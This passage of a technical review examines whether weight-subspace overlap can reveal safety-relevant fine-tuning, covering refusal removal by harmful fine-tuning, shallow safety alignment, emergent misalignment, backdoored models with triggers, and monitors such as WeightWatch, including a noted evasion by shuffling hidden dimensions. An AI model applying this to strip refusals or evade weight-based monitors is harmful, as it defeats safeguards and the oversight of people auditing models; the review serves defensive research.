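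In the SFT runs, fine-tuning changed the weights about 2.5 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions. But this change was nearly perpendicular to the pattern of weights that the edit had removed, so it did not restore the old connection between inputs and outputs.

Glass and colleagues did not trace how the models started refusing again. They measured only the edited matrices (the attention and feed-forward output matrices), so changes in the query, key or value matrices may have contributed.

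They also didn't measure subspace overlap. Along random directions, the updates averaged 0.55% of the strength of the original weights, which suggests that their overall relative size was of roughly the same order. That is small, but well over a hundred times the size of Sandha and colleagues' update. The result is therefore stronger evidence against checking for one known change in the weights than against overlap scores in general. An auditor who found the edit intact would have wrongly concluded that these models still complied with almost every harmful request.

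### Even weight changes with uneven effects

Measuring the size of the change in each layer can also be misleading. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train coding models from the same starting point with different rewards. A strict reward required a program to pass every test. A loose one used only tests with small inputs, so slow programs could also earn it. Models trained with the loose reward wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while those trained with the strict reward wrote more that gave wrong answers.

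The share of hard problems solved was nearly the same, so this score also did not reflect the change in behavior. Zheng and colleagues then created intermediate and more extreme models by moving the weights along the line through a loose and a strict model. Forty-seven percent of the hard problems were solvable at some points on this line but not at others.

In a 64-layer model with 32 billion parameters, the squared difference between the loose and strict weights was spread almost evenly over the layers, except for the first two, which changed less. Within each layer, it was also spread over many directions, with the ten strongest accounting for only 10% to 19% of it.

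The behavioral effect was much more concentrated than the weight difference. Zheng and colleagues built hybrid models by taking some layers from one model and the rest from the other. Swapping the middle 32 layers reproduced the entire shift between time-limit failures and wrong answers. Swapping eight of those layers reproduced about half of the shift, although they contained about an eighth of the weight difference. Swapping the first and last 16 layers had almost no effect.

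Any similarity score averaged over this model's layers would count the inert layers as much as the important ones, and the important layers can't be identified by the size of their weight changes. The study is indirect evidence about overlap because it compares two models that have both been through reinforcement learning, not a base model and its fine-tuned version. It also analyzes the difference between the models' weights instead of the rotation of their leading subspaces.

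### Emergent misalignment from low-rank updates

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after a model trains on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. After low-rank LoRA training, 3.4% of the replies were coherent but misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

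Rank-1 training also shifted the model's activations toward a direction associated with misaligned replies (the cosine between the shift and that direction was +0.17), while full fine-tuning shifted them away from it (−0.10). Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and they conclude that update size does not explain the difference between the methods. They suggest that becoming generally harmful is a shortcut that lowers the error on the narrow examples, and that a method with more capacity can learn the specific coding behavior instead. However, more capacity does not always prevent misalignment, since full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made about 24% of replies misaligned.

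A rank-1 update can be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with a single rank-1 update and a scaling factor α of 256, while its rank-32 version used an α of 64. With LoRA's standard scaling, α/r, the rank-1 update would be multiplied by 256 and the rank-32 update by 2. Such a strong single direction might become an intruder dimension. But a single LoRA update changes only one weight matrix, so an overlap averaged over the whole model would barely fall.

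Rao and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on superficial features of the data. In their first experiments, about 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to reverse the misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They saw no strong change on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions. An auditor who used only that benchmark could miss the shift in behavior too.

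*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether removing a small set of misalignment-related directions prevents broad misalignment. Removing them from the model's activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment to 0.0%. Removing them from a low-rank weight update left it at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% when no directions were removed.

The activations can still move along a direction that the update can't write to. An update in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, and the frozen weights there may already turn those inputs into activity along the blocked direction. This is one possible explanation for the result, and it means a behavior can depend on a direction in the activations without the weights changing along that direction.

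### Does reinforcement learning only draw out existing abilities?

One could reply that we should expect preserved structure in these cases, because reinforcement learning may mostly make a model use abilities it already has. If the base model already contains the necessary skills, training should need to change its leading directions very little. Zhu and colleagues cite arguments that even the finished model stays close to the base model in KL divergence.

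Suppose a base model solves a type of math problem in 5% of attempts. It would have a 96% chance of getting at least one right in 64 attempts, so it already has the ability. Reinforcement learning might then raise the success rate to 60% just by making the correct solutions more likely. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model, averaged over the trained model's own solutions, would be only about 1.1 nats per solution, or 0.0011 nats per token for a 1,000-token solution. A change this small could plausibly leave the leading subspaces in place.

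This may well be why overlap stays high after RLVR, but stable subspaces are not good evidence that training added no new abilities. One of the models that Zhu and colleagues examined also had stable leading subspaces after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, yet its developers argue that such long training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Whether a behavior is new or was already available matters little for safety. A model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime may still be able to answer, and fine-tuning only has to make it more likely to do so. The models in Glass and colleagues' study changed in the opposite direction, returning to refusals learned before the edit. If drawing out existing behavior requires little change to the leading subspaces, a loss of refusals is among the changes an overlap score is most likely to miss.

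## Shallow safety training and the size of the weight change

Researchers often call safety training shallow, but the word has at least three meanings. Safety training may affect only the first few tokens of a reply, change the weights very little, or act through only a few layers or directions. The word also suggests that safety training leaves most of the model unchanged. If that were right, a model might lose its refusals without any visible change in its leading subspaces.

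*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reviews findings about localized changes in later layers, the first few output tokens and a critical 3% of parameters. It says all three suggest that safety training works through "subtle, targeted weight changes", although the finding about output tokens concerns probabilities, not weights.

### Shallow, small and localized

It helps to use "shallow" only for an effect on the first few tokens, and to call the other two properties "small" and "localized". Three invented examples show that none of these properties implies another.

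| Change to a model | Shallow? | Small? | Localized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training makes it open with a refusal, and someone then reorders all its hidden units | Yes | No | No |
| Full fine-tuning nudges every weight slightly, so that it prefers British spelling | No | Yes | No |
| A strong rank-1 update to one matrix makes it reply in French | No | No | Yes |

Reordering the hidden units leaves every output the same, so the effect on replies stays shallow even though the weights change in every layer. The French update is large compared with the matrix it changes, but not compared with the whole model.

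In real training, a small weight change can also affect behavior throughout a long session. Sandha and colleagues' tiny update to a coding model, for example, improved sessions of dozens of actions.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues introduced the idea of shallow safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 to judge the answers.

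The chat models' refusals were formulaic. Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the Llama chat model. All of the model's refusals in a set of 50 harmful requests started with "I", and 96% started with "I cannot fulfill".

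Qi and colleagues then began the base models' replies with the opening words of a refusal and let the models continue. The table shows how often the replies were harmful.

| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the response with a few words of refusal made the base models nearly as safe as the chat models. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the instructions that were refused, so a model already learns in pretraining how to continue a refusal, and safety training only has to make it start one.

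To test whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each instruction. At each position in the answer, they gave the base and chat models the same preceding text and calculated the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The chat models were very unlikely to start a harmful answer, but once one had started, their predictions were much closer to the base models'.

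The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor, but the second factor matters whenever a harmful answer gets started anyway. The Llama chat model produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time when 40 tokens were.

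### Six training steps

Further training can quickly reverse this behavior. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on harmful answers, its rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The output distribution again changed most at the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved, but the optimizer settings in their appendix allow a rough estimate. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00002. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Six steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.00012. Steps can be somewhat longer when gradients grow, but with the paper's momentum settings (0.5 and 0.999), the total stays below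 0.00015.

The paper gives no weight sizes, but if a typical weight is about 0.02, the change is about 0.6% of it. The change is also about equal to the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values near 0.02, so a typical weight stored in that format would move by about one gap at most.

If every entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix moves by 0.00012, the update has a Frobenius norm of 4,096 × 0.00012, or 0.49. Its spectral norm depends on the pattern of signs:

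- With random signs, the spectral norm is only about 0.015.
- With signs that form a rank-1 pattern, it is the full 0.49.

The rank-1 case could arise from a single token, whose gradient is a rank-1 matrix. The matrix of that gradient's signs, which determines the optimizer's first step, is also rank-1. But a real batch combines many tokens, so the true spectral norm probably lies between these extremes.

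Even 0.49 is well below 1.28, the critical strength for a Gaussian matrix with entries of this size. It is also below about 0.85, the threshold after allowing for the early crossings Xie and Alanwar observed. The six steps therefore probably created no new dominant direction.

An update below the critical strength can still strongly affect a layer's output. If every input entry is 1 or −1, with signs matching those of a rank-1 update, this 0.6% change in the weights changes the output by about 38%, because the small changes add up while the base weights' contributions mostly cancel.

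The estimate doesn't show that subspace overlap stayed high, and Qi and colleagues didn't measure that overlap. Some neighboring singular values may differ by far less than 0.49, and perturbation theory would then allow their singular vectors to rotate by a large angle. Real weight matrices also aren't Gaussian, and training doesn't place its updates at random.

### Equal amounts of training, unequal safety

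Fine-tuning on harmless data gives more direct evidence that the amount of weight change is a poor guide to safety. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model for more than 600 steps on each of two ordinary tasks, summarizing dialogues and writing database queries. They repeated the training with a warmup that raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

| Training data | Harmful answers, no warmup | Harmful answers, warmup | Task score, no warmup | Task score, warmup |
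|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

If the learning rate is otherwise constant, a ten-step warmup reduces the total distance the weights can travel by less than 1%. The final updates were therefore probably similar in size, but the models differed greatly in safety.

Without a warmup, most of the damage occurred within the first ten steps, by which point the rate of harmful answers had reached 22.1% for summaries and 13.6% for database queries. Qi and colleagues suggest that the chat model tends to begin helpful answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples start directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may also disturb the refusal openings. Because AdamW rescales gradients, the size of these gradients would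 mainly affect the direction of the early steps, not their length.

Another experiment protected the first tokens directly. At position t, Qi and colleagues multiplied the usual gradient by

wₜ = 2/(1 + exp(βₜ·rₜ))

Here rₜ is how much the log-probability of the training token has risen since fine-tuning began, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint. In the experiments, βₜ was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once rₜ reaches 1 nat, the gradient shrinks to 24% of its usual size at the second token but only to 95% at the sixth.

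After training on harmful answers, the Llama model's rate of harmful output was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. The score on dialogue summaries fell from 51.7% to 50.1%. Using β = 2 at every position was even safer, but accuracy after training on math problems was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The successful version left most of the reply free to change and put no explicit limit on the weights. It also relied on a warmup; without it, the rate of harmful output was 29.1%.

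### Why the effect gathers at the start

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow safety training to gaps in the training data. Supervised training rarely includes answers that begin harmfully and then refuse, because people writing example answers have no reason to produce them. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

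Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on gradients in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. In supervised training, the gradient for the correct token's logit is 1 minus the token's current probability in size. It is 0.99 if the base model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.01, and falls to 0.01 if that probability is 0.99. They prove that when a base model is nearly certain of every later token in a refusal, training starts with almost no gradient at those positions.

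Real models' predictions are less certain than the proof assumes. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but leveled off at roughly 0.5, so gradients from individual examples remain substantial. These gradients can still cancel on average if the base model already gives each wording a probability close to its frequency in the training refusals.

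*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration to position itself, on the grounds that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilute their gradients. The warmup experiments better fit the explanation based on predictability, since the large gradients appeared where the training data differed from the opening the chat model predicted.

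### Safety training that reaches further into a reply

If the cause is missing training data, adding that data should help. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They also included ordinary instruction examples to preserve the model's other abilities. After this training, the model diverged substantially more from the base model at later tokens. The table shows rates of harmful output.

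| Test | Original chat model | Model trained to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already has 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already has 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After training on harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The deeper effect on replies made the model much safer in the first three tests but only partly protected it against deliberate harmful training. This effect did not necessarily require a large weight change. The training took about 160 steps at the same learning rate. If the steps had independent directions, a weight would typically move by about 0.00025, or roughly 1% of 0.02. If they all pointed the same way, it would move by 16% of 0.02.

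Later methods extend the effect further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training reduces the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, a staged training schedule increased the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0. With natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely. Even the baseline had a considerable effect deep into the reply, so shallowness is a matter of degree. These figures are for specific unsafe texts, and a model might still express the same content in other words.

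*SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. The trained model diverged strongly from the base model throughout its replies to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts. An average over ordinary use would therefore barely show the change.

A strong effect on many early tokens still doesn't guarantee safety later. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage within a refusal can make the rest of the reply harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. They therefore train the model to return to its refusal after harmful passages at random positions, focusing on the ones where it is most likely to continue harmfully.

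Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, take the opposite approach and use the opening's influence. Their models assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision. Across five tests with multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. The new format alone raised it to 66.3%. Training mainly affected the short passage before the answer, so a shallow change can produce a robust defense. But refusals of harmless requests also increased, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one benchmark.

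### A few important words

Safety training may also concentrate on particular words, wherever they occur in a reply. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B on safe replies to harmful questions. They averaged the difference in each token's probability over all positions and selected the 50 tokens whose probability was most increased in the chat version. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma.

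Raising the scores of these 50 tokens throughout generation cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Preventing the model from using the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens. But because blocking them all had a modest effect, the results are better evidence that the tokens can induce refusals than that refusals require them.

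They also developed a fine-tuning method that keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to the original chat model's and leaves other tokens largely unconstrained. In tests on several models, attacks after fine-tuning succeeded 5.75% to 9.27% of the time on one safety benchmark and 13.5% to 29.5% of the time on another, with task accuracy similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Like the constraint on the first five tokens, this method controls selected outputs rather than the geometry of the weights.

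### Few directions or few layers

Two 2024 studies gave early evidence about how safety training changes weights. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each request combines a task with a subject. Some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" is not. They then applied three safety training methods and examined the updates to feed-forward matrices in the last two layers.

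The safety updates' output directions lay largely outside the space that accounts for 99% of the base matrix's squared Frobenius norm. Updates from ordinary instruction training lay much more within it. A few input directions of the safety updates responded strongly to unsafe requests and hardly at all to safe ones. Jain and colleagues report similar results for Llama chat models.

This resembles the constructed rank-one example with perfect overlap, so overlap may well have stayed high in these models. But an update that also acts on the leading input directions can tilt the leading output directions, even if its outputs lie outside those directions. Jain and colleagues describe the weight changes as minimal, though these measurements cover the updates' directions, not their size.

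The same study helps explain why safety training can fail on unusual prompts. Successful attacks produced activations similar to those from safe requests, so the safety update barely affected them.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of the weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for safety but not for general abilities. These made up about 3% of individual weights, or about 2.5% of directions when ranked by their effect on layer outputs. Removing them raised the rate of successful attacks from 0 to over 90%, while general abilities mostly survived.

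A localized change like this can still be large. If the removed weights are of typical size, removing 3% of the weights gives a relative update size of √0.03, or about 17%. That is nearly 30 times the estimate for Qi and colleagues' six steps, which had a similar effect on harmful answers.

A model can also lose its refusals through changes to parts that did not originally support them. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights protected the model only against minor changes. They suggest that further training can create new pathways around the original mechanism.

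Later work also complicates the view that safety behavior is localized. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* finds that dampening a few vectors in the feed-forward layers only partly explains how preference training reduces toxic output. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made refusals much less sensitive to weight changes, but that harmless fine-tuning made refusals sensitive again to changes in the output matrices of the last feed-forward layers. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that some refusal behavior is modular but argues that this doesn't make safety as a whole a filter added to an unchanged model.

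### Overlap and safety in the same models

Several studies come close, but none appears to report both the subspace overlap between base and fine-tuned weight matrices and safety scores for the same models.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on safe replies to harmful requests. LoRA fine-tuning cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 36.6% to 0.9%, while a conversation score went from 7.65 to 7.64. Full fine-tuning on the same data cut the success rate to 0.1% but lowered the conversation score to 6.64. They argue that LoRA preserves other abilities because its update is largely orthogonal to the base matrix's subspace.

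That comparison is between the update and the base matrix, so it doesn't determine the overlap between the base and fine-tuned matrices. An orthogonal update may be too small to change the top k directions, which leaves the overlap at 1, or large enough to replace one of them with a new direction.

Ponkshe and colleagues measured both overlap and harmfulness, but they measured overlap between updates from different kinds of training. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compares base and fine-tuned matrices using principal angles and also reports task success. However, it keeps all the singular vectors, so every principal angle is zero for a full-rank square matrix, regardless of what training changed.

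So far, changes in activations have a clearer link to safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked refusal-related activations in Llama 3.1 8B during harmful fine-tuning and found that their deterioration closely matched the rise in successful attacks.

The OLMo 3 models would allow a direct test with weight matrices because their weights are public and their unsafe answers dropped sharply after supervised training. A useful study would report the overlap at several values of k for every matrix, the gap at each cutoff, and the update's spectral norm. It would also need the KL divergence at each token on harmful prompts to show whether the change in behavior was shallow.

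## Whether the weight difference reveals more than the whole matrix

Subspace overlap compares the leading directions of W with those of W + ΔW. An auditor who has both matrices can also compute the singular value decomposition of their difference, ΔW. This can clearly reveal an update that is far too weak to disturb the leading directions of W, because the base matrix no longer obscures it.

### Why subtraction helps

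In the earlier constructed example, the rank-one update uvᵀ made the model comply with a narrow class of requests while the overlap stayed at exactly 1. But ΔW equals uvᵀ, so its first singular vectors, u and v, give the direction in which the layer's output moves and the input direction that triggers the change.

A real update also contains many small changes unrelated to the behavior in question. Suppose ΔW = θuvᵀ + N, where N is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of Gaussian noise. To create a separate singular value, θ must again exceed s√d, but s is now the standard deviation of the noise rather than of the base weights. The table gives the results for θ = 0.64.

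| Matrix | Standard deviation of the background | Critical strength | Cosine between u and the leading output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| W + ΔW | 0.02 | 1.28 | about 0 |
| ΔW | 0.0001 | 0.0064 | 0.99995 |

Subtraction lowers the threshold by a factor of 200 here. It helps less when a behavior depends on many weak directions, as it might after full fine-tuning.

Zhong and Raghunathan give an idealized reason to expect the singular vectors of ΔW to reflect the training data. Suppose gradient descent trains one layer on a single fixed input v. Each step adds a matrix of the form avᵀ, where a depends on the error at that step. The sum has the same form, so the total update has rank 1 and its input direction is v. With many examples, components that the inputs share, such as the effect of a backdoor's trigger phrase, can add up. The argument is only an intuition for real training, where earlier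 layers also change and optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradients.

### Monitoring a model along its changed directions

Zhong and Raghunathan turned the idea into a monitoring method, which they call WeightWatch:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights in two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix. Both write to the residual stream.
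2. Decompose each difference and keep its 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between that direction and the activations after the layer.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token's cosine falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

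The method requires neither the fine-tuning data nor examples of bad behavior. Its false alarm rate is also easy to bound. If n − 1 conversations set a range and the next one comes from the same distribution, it has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest of the n. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is about 5% for 1,160 ranges and 45,000 conversations.

The main tests used versions of Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appears. The table shows how often the method flagged a triggered conversation by the end of the model's reply, and how often it flagged an ordinary one.

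| Training method | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned preferences | A secret string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

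The paper's headline detection range of 93% to 100% leaves out the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result there to two of the three trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which appear often in ordinary conversations. When they trained another model with three unusual words, the detection rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation. The new model was also somewhat incoherent, which may have made detection harder. In the fully fine-tuned models, better training data raised detection from 56% to 100% for the trigger that requires two words.

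Subtracting the original weights made detection much more reliable in the five models with poisoned preferences. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned matrices directly, the method flagged every triggered prompt in two models but only 41%, 7% and 6% in the others, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. When they decomposed the weight difference instead, it flagged at least 98.7% in all five, with a false alarm rate below 1%. These results show that the leading directions of the whole matrix often leave out those that fine-tuning made important, though the experiment did not measure subspace overlap before and after fine-tuning.

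The direction of a change also mattered more than its size. Another detector measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations in a middle layer. It caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model and 11.5% in another, and it also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. Fine-tuning had trained these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, so both kinds of prompt produced large changes. In one model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from harmful ones was the twelfth strongest in its matrix's update, so a monitor limited to first singular vectors would have missed it.

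The method also detects questions about topics that training tried to remove. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of conversations about harmful content in a model that responds to such content with nonsense. In a similar model meant to forget hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36% of conversations about those topics.

Removing the component of the activations along the flagged directions can reverse such training. This recovered 77% of the third model's lost score on hazardous biology, though at a more sensitive setting that raised the false alarm rate to 8.5%. It worked poorly for the Harry Potter model, which began to mention the series again but attributed it to R.L. Stine. A direction can therefore be useful for detecting a topic without controlling what the model says about it.

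An attacker who knows about the method could evade it by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions, so that subtracting the base weights no longer compares matching entries. But this would make the weight difference very large, and a simple check of its size would reveal the manipulation.

### Comparing an update with a clean one

One update can serve as a reference for another. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models that describe images and answer questions about them. They fine-tuned the adapter, a small network that converts image features into inputs for the language model, on 3,000 examples. In the backdoored versions, a trigger in the image made the model output an attacker's phrase. The researchers calculated the principal angles between the top five input directions of the backdoored update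 and those of a clean one.

Across six kinds of attack, most of the angles were below 30°, but one exceeded 70°. The two updates had nearly identical singular values, so comparing their size, or how that size was distributed across directions, would not have revealed the backdoor. The average squared cosine would also have obscured it, because four angles below 30° and one above 70° give an average between 0.60 and 0.82, which moderate differences in all five directions could also produce.

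To repair the model, Yang and colleagues remove the unfamiliar directions from the update:

W(repaired) = W(backdoored) − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

The columns of D are the input directions of the backdoored update whose angle exceeds 50°. Removing these unfamiliar directions from the update reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero in LLaVA-1.5 7B. Keeping only these directions also gave a low success rate, so the backdoor also depended on directions it shared with ordinary training. Four existing defenses, including further training on clean data, left at least 93% of the update's squared size along the unfamiliar directions.

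An auditor rarely has a clean version of the same model, so Yang and colleagues trained the original adapter on a few clean examples. After two steps of eight examples each, the unfamiliar directions they found had a cosine above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model. The clean examples must represent the task well, because a legitimate skill missing from them might also produce an unfamiliar direction, and an auditor can't distinguish it from a backdoor by the angle alone.

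### Directions for a chosen trait

An auditor may want to follow one trait, such as the tendency to refuse, rather than look for anything unusual. They can decompose ΔW and label the directions afterward. Zhong and Raghunathan ran 1 million conversations through instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had GPT-5.1 summarize the conversations at both extremes of each direction. About 5.5% of the directions in Llama and Qwen had labels mentioning refusals, compared with 1.6% in OLMo.

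The labels are an imperfect guide to behavior. Emoji appeared in 26 labels for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji labels and used emoji the most, but the labels didn't show that OLMo uses them far more than Llama. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet it appeared in none of the labels.

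A trait direction can also come from deliberate training. If T is the weight change from teaching a copy of the model a trait, the cosine between T and another update is

cos(T, ΔW) = tr(TᵀΔW) / (‖T‖_F·‖ΔW‖_F)

A positive value means the update moves the weights toward the trained copy, and a negative value means it moves them away. Subspace overlap can't distinguish these directions, because T and −T have the same subspaces. Their overlap is 1, while their cosine is −1. However, a cosine near zero doesn't rule out the trait, because training can reach the same behavior through different weights. In the refusal-editing experiments by Glass and colleagues, for example, refusals returned through weight changes nearly perpendicular to those that had removed them.

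Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, built a trait direction for safety by training two safe chat models on 500 harmful answers and reversing the sign of the weight change. They use this safety vector to repair models rather than monitor them, and their method assumes that safety has its own subspace.

### The case for a safety subspace

According to Zhou and colleagues, safety information occupies a low-rank subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from a model's general abilities. They say a safety vector mixes this information with a component that suppresses general abilities. To separate the two, they run 128 harmful requests paired with safe refusals through the safe model and decompose each layer's outputs. They then project the safety vector onto the leading directions of those outputs and add the result to a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

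They tested this after LoRA training on classifying news articles by topic. The refusal rates in the table come from two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and CATQA.

| Model | Version | Task accuracy | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, CATQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 91% | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With the whole safety vector | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With its low-rank part | 92% | 100% | 93% |
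| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 86% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With the whole safety vector | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With its low-rank part | 85% | 100% | 100% |

The projection made little difference for Qwen but a large difference for Llama, where the whole vector lowered accuracy and restored fewer refusals than the low-rank part. On a second classification task, Llama's accuracy was 64% with the low-rank part and 25% with the whole vector.

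Other methods try to protect safety during fine-tuning. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GuardSpace, which decomposes WC instead of W, where C = XXᵀ and X holds the inputs a layer receives on harmful prompts. The leading components are therefore those that respond most strongly to these prompts. GuardSpace freezes them and trains only the weakest components, as a LoRA update BA.

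It also multiplies the update by a projector P onto the directions in which C is zero. Since PX = 0, the layer's output on the sampled inputs changes by BAPX = 0, however large the update becomes. If this holds in every trained layer, each layer passes the same values to the next, and the network's output on those inputs stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on math problems and obtained an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%. AsFT, an earlier method that penalizes updates along harmful directions, had a harmful score of 14.4% and an accuracy of 26.0%. Averaged over three tasks, the harmful score was 2.4%, compared with 8.1% for AsFT, and accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 67.9%. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same principle in reverse, confining safety training to directions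 that inputs from general tasks do not use.

GuardSpace's guarantee covers only the sampled inputs, and a new harmful prompt may have components outside the space those inputs span. Both methods could also work without a subspace that serves safety alone, because freezing or restoring certain directions could protect refusals even if the same directions support many other abilities.

### Directions that strengthen both useful and harmful learning

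Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether such directions are specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base weights from those of the developer's aligned version and decomposed the difference, called the alignment update. They trained the aligned model further on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only UₖUₖᵀΔW, the part of the new update that lay in the top-k output subspace of the alignment update.

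Two controls use the same number of directions. One picks singular vectors of the alignment update at random instead of taking the strongest, and the other takes the leading singular vectors of a random matrix. The table compares the strongest quarter of the alignment directions with the same number from a random matrix. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Math accuracy before training; after | Top quarter kept | Random quarter kept | Harmfulness before training; after | Top quarter kept | Random quarter kept |
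|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13%; 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80; 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47%; 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55; 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61%; 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47; 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
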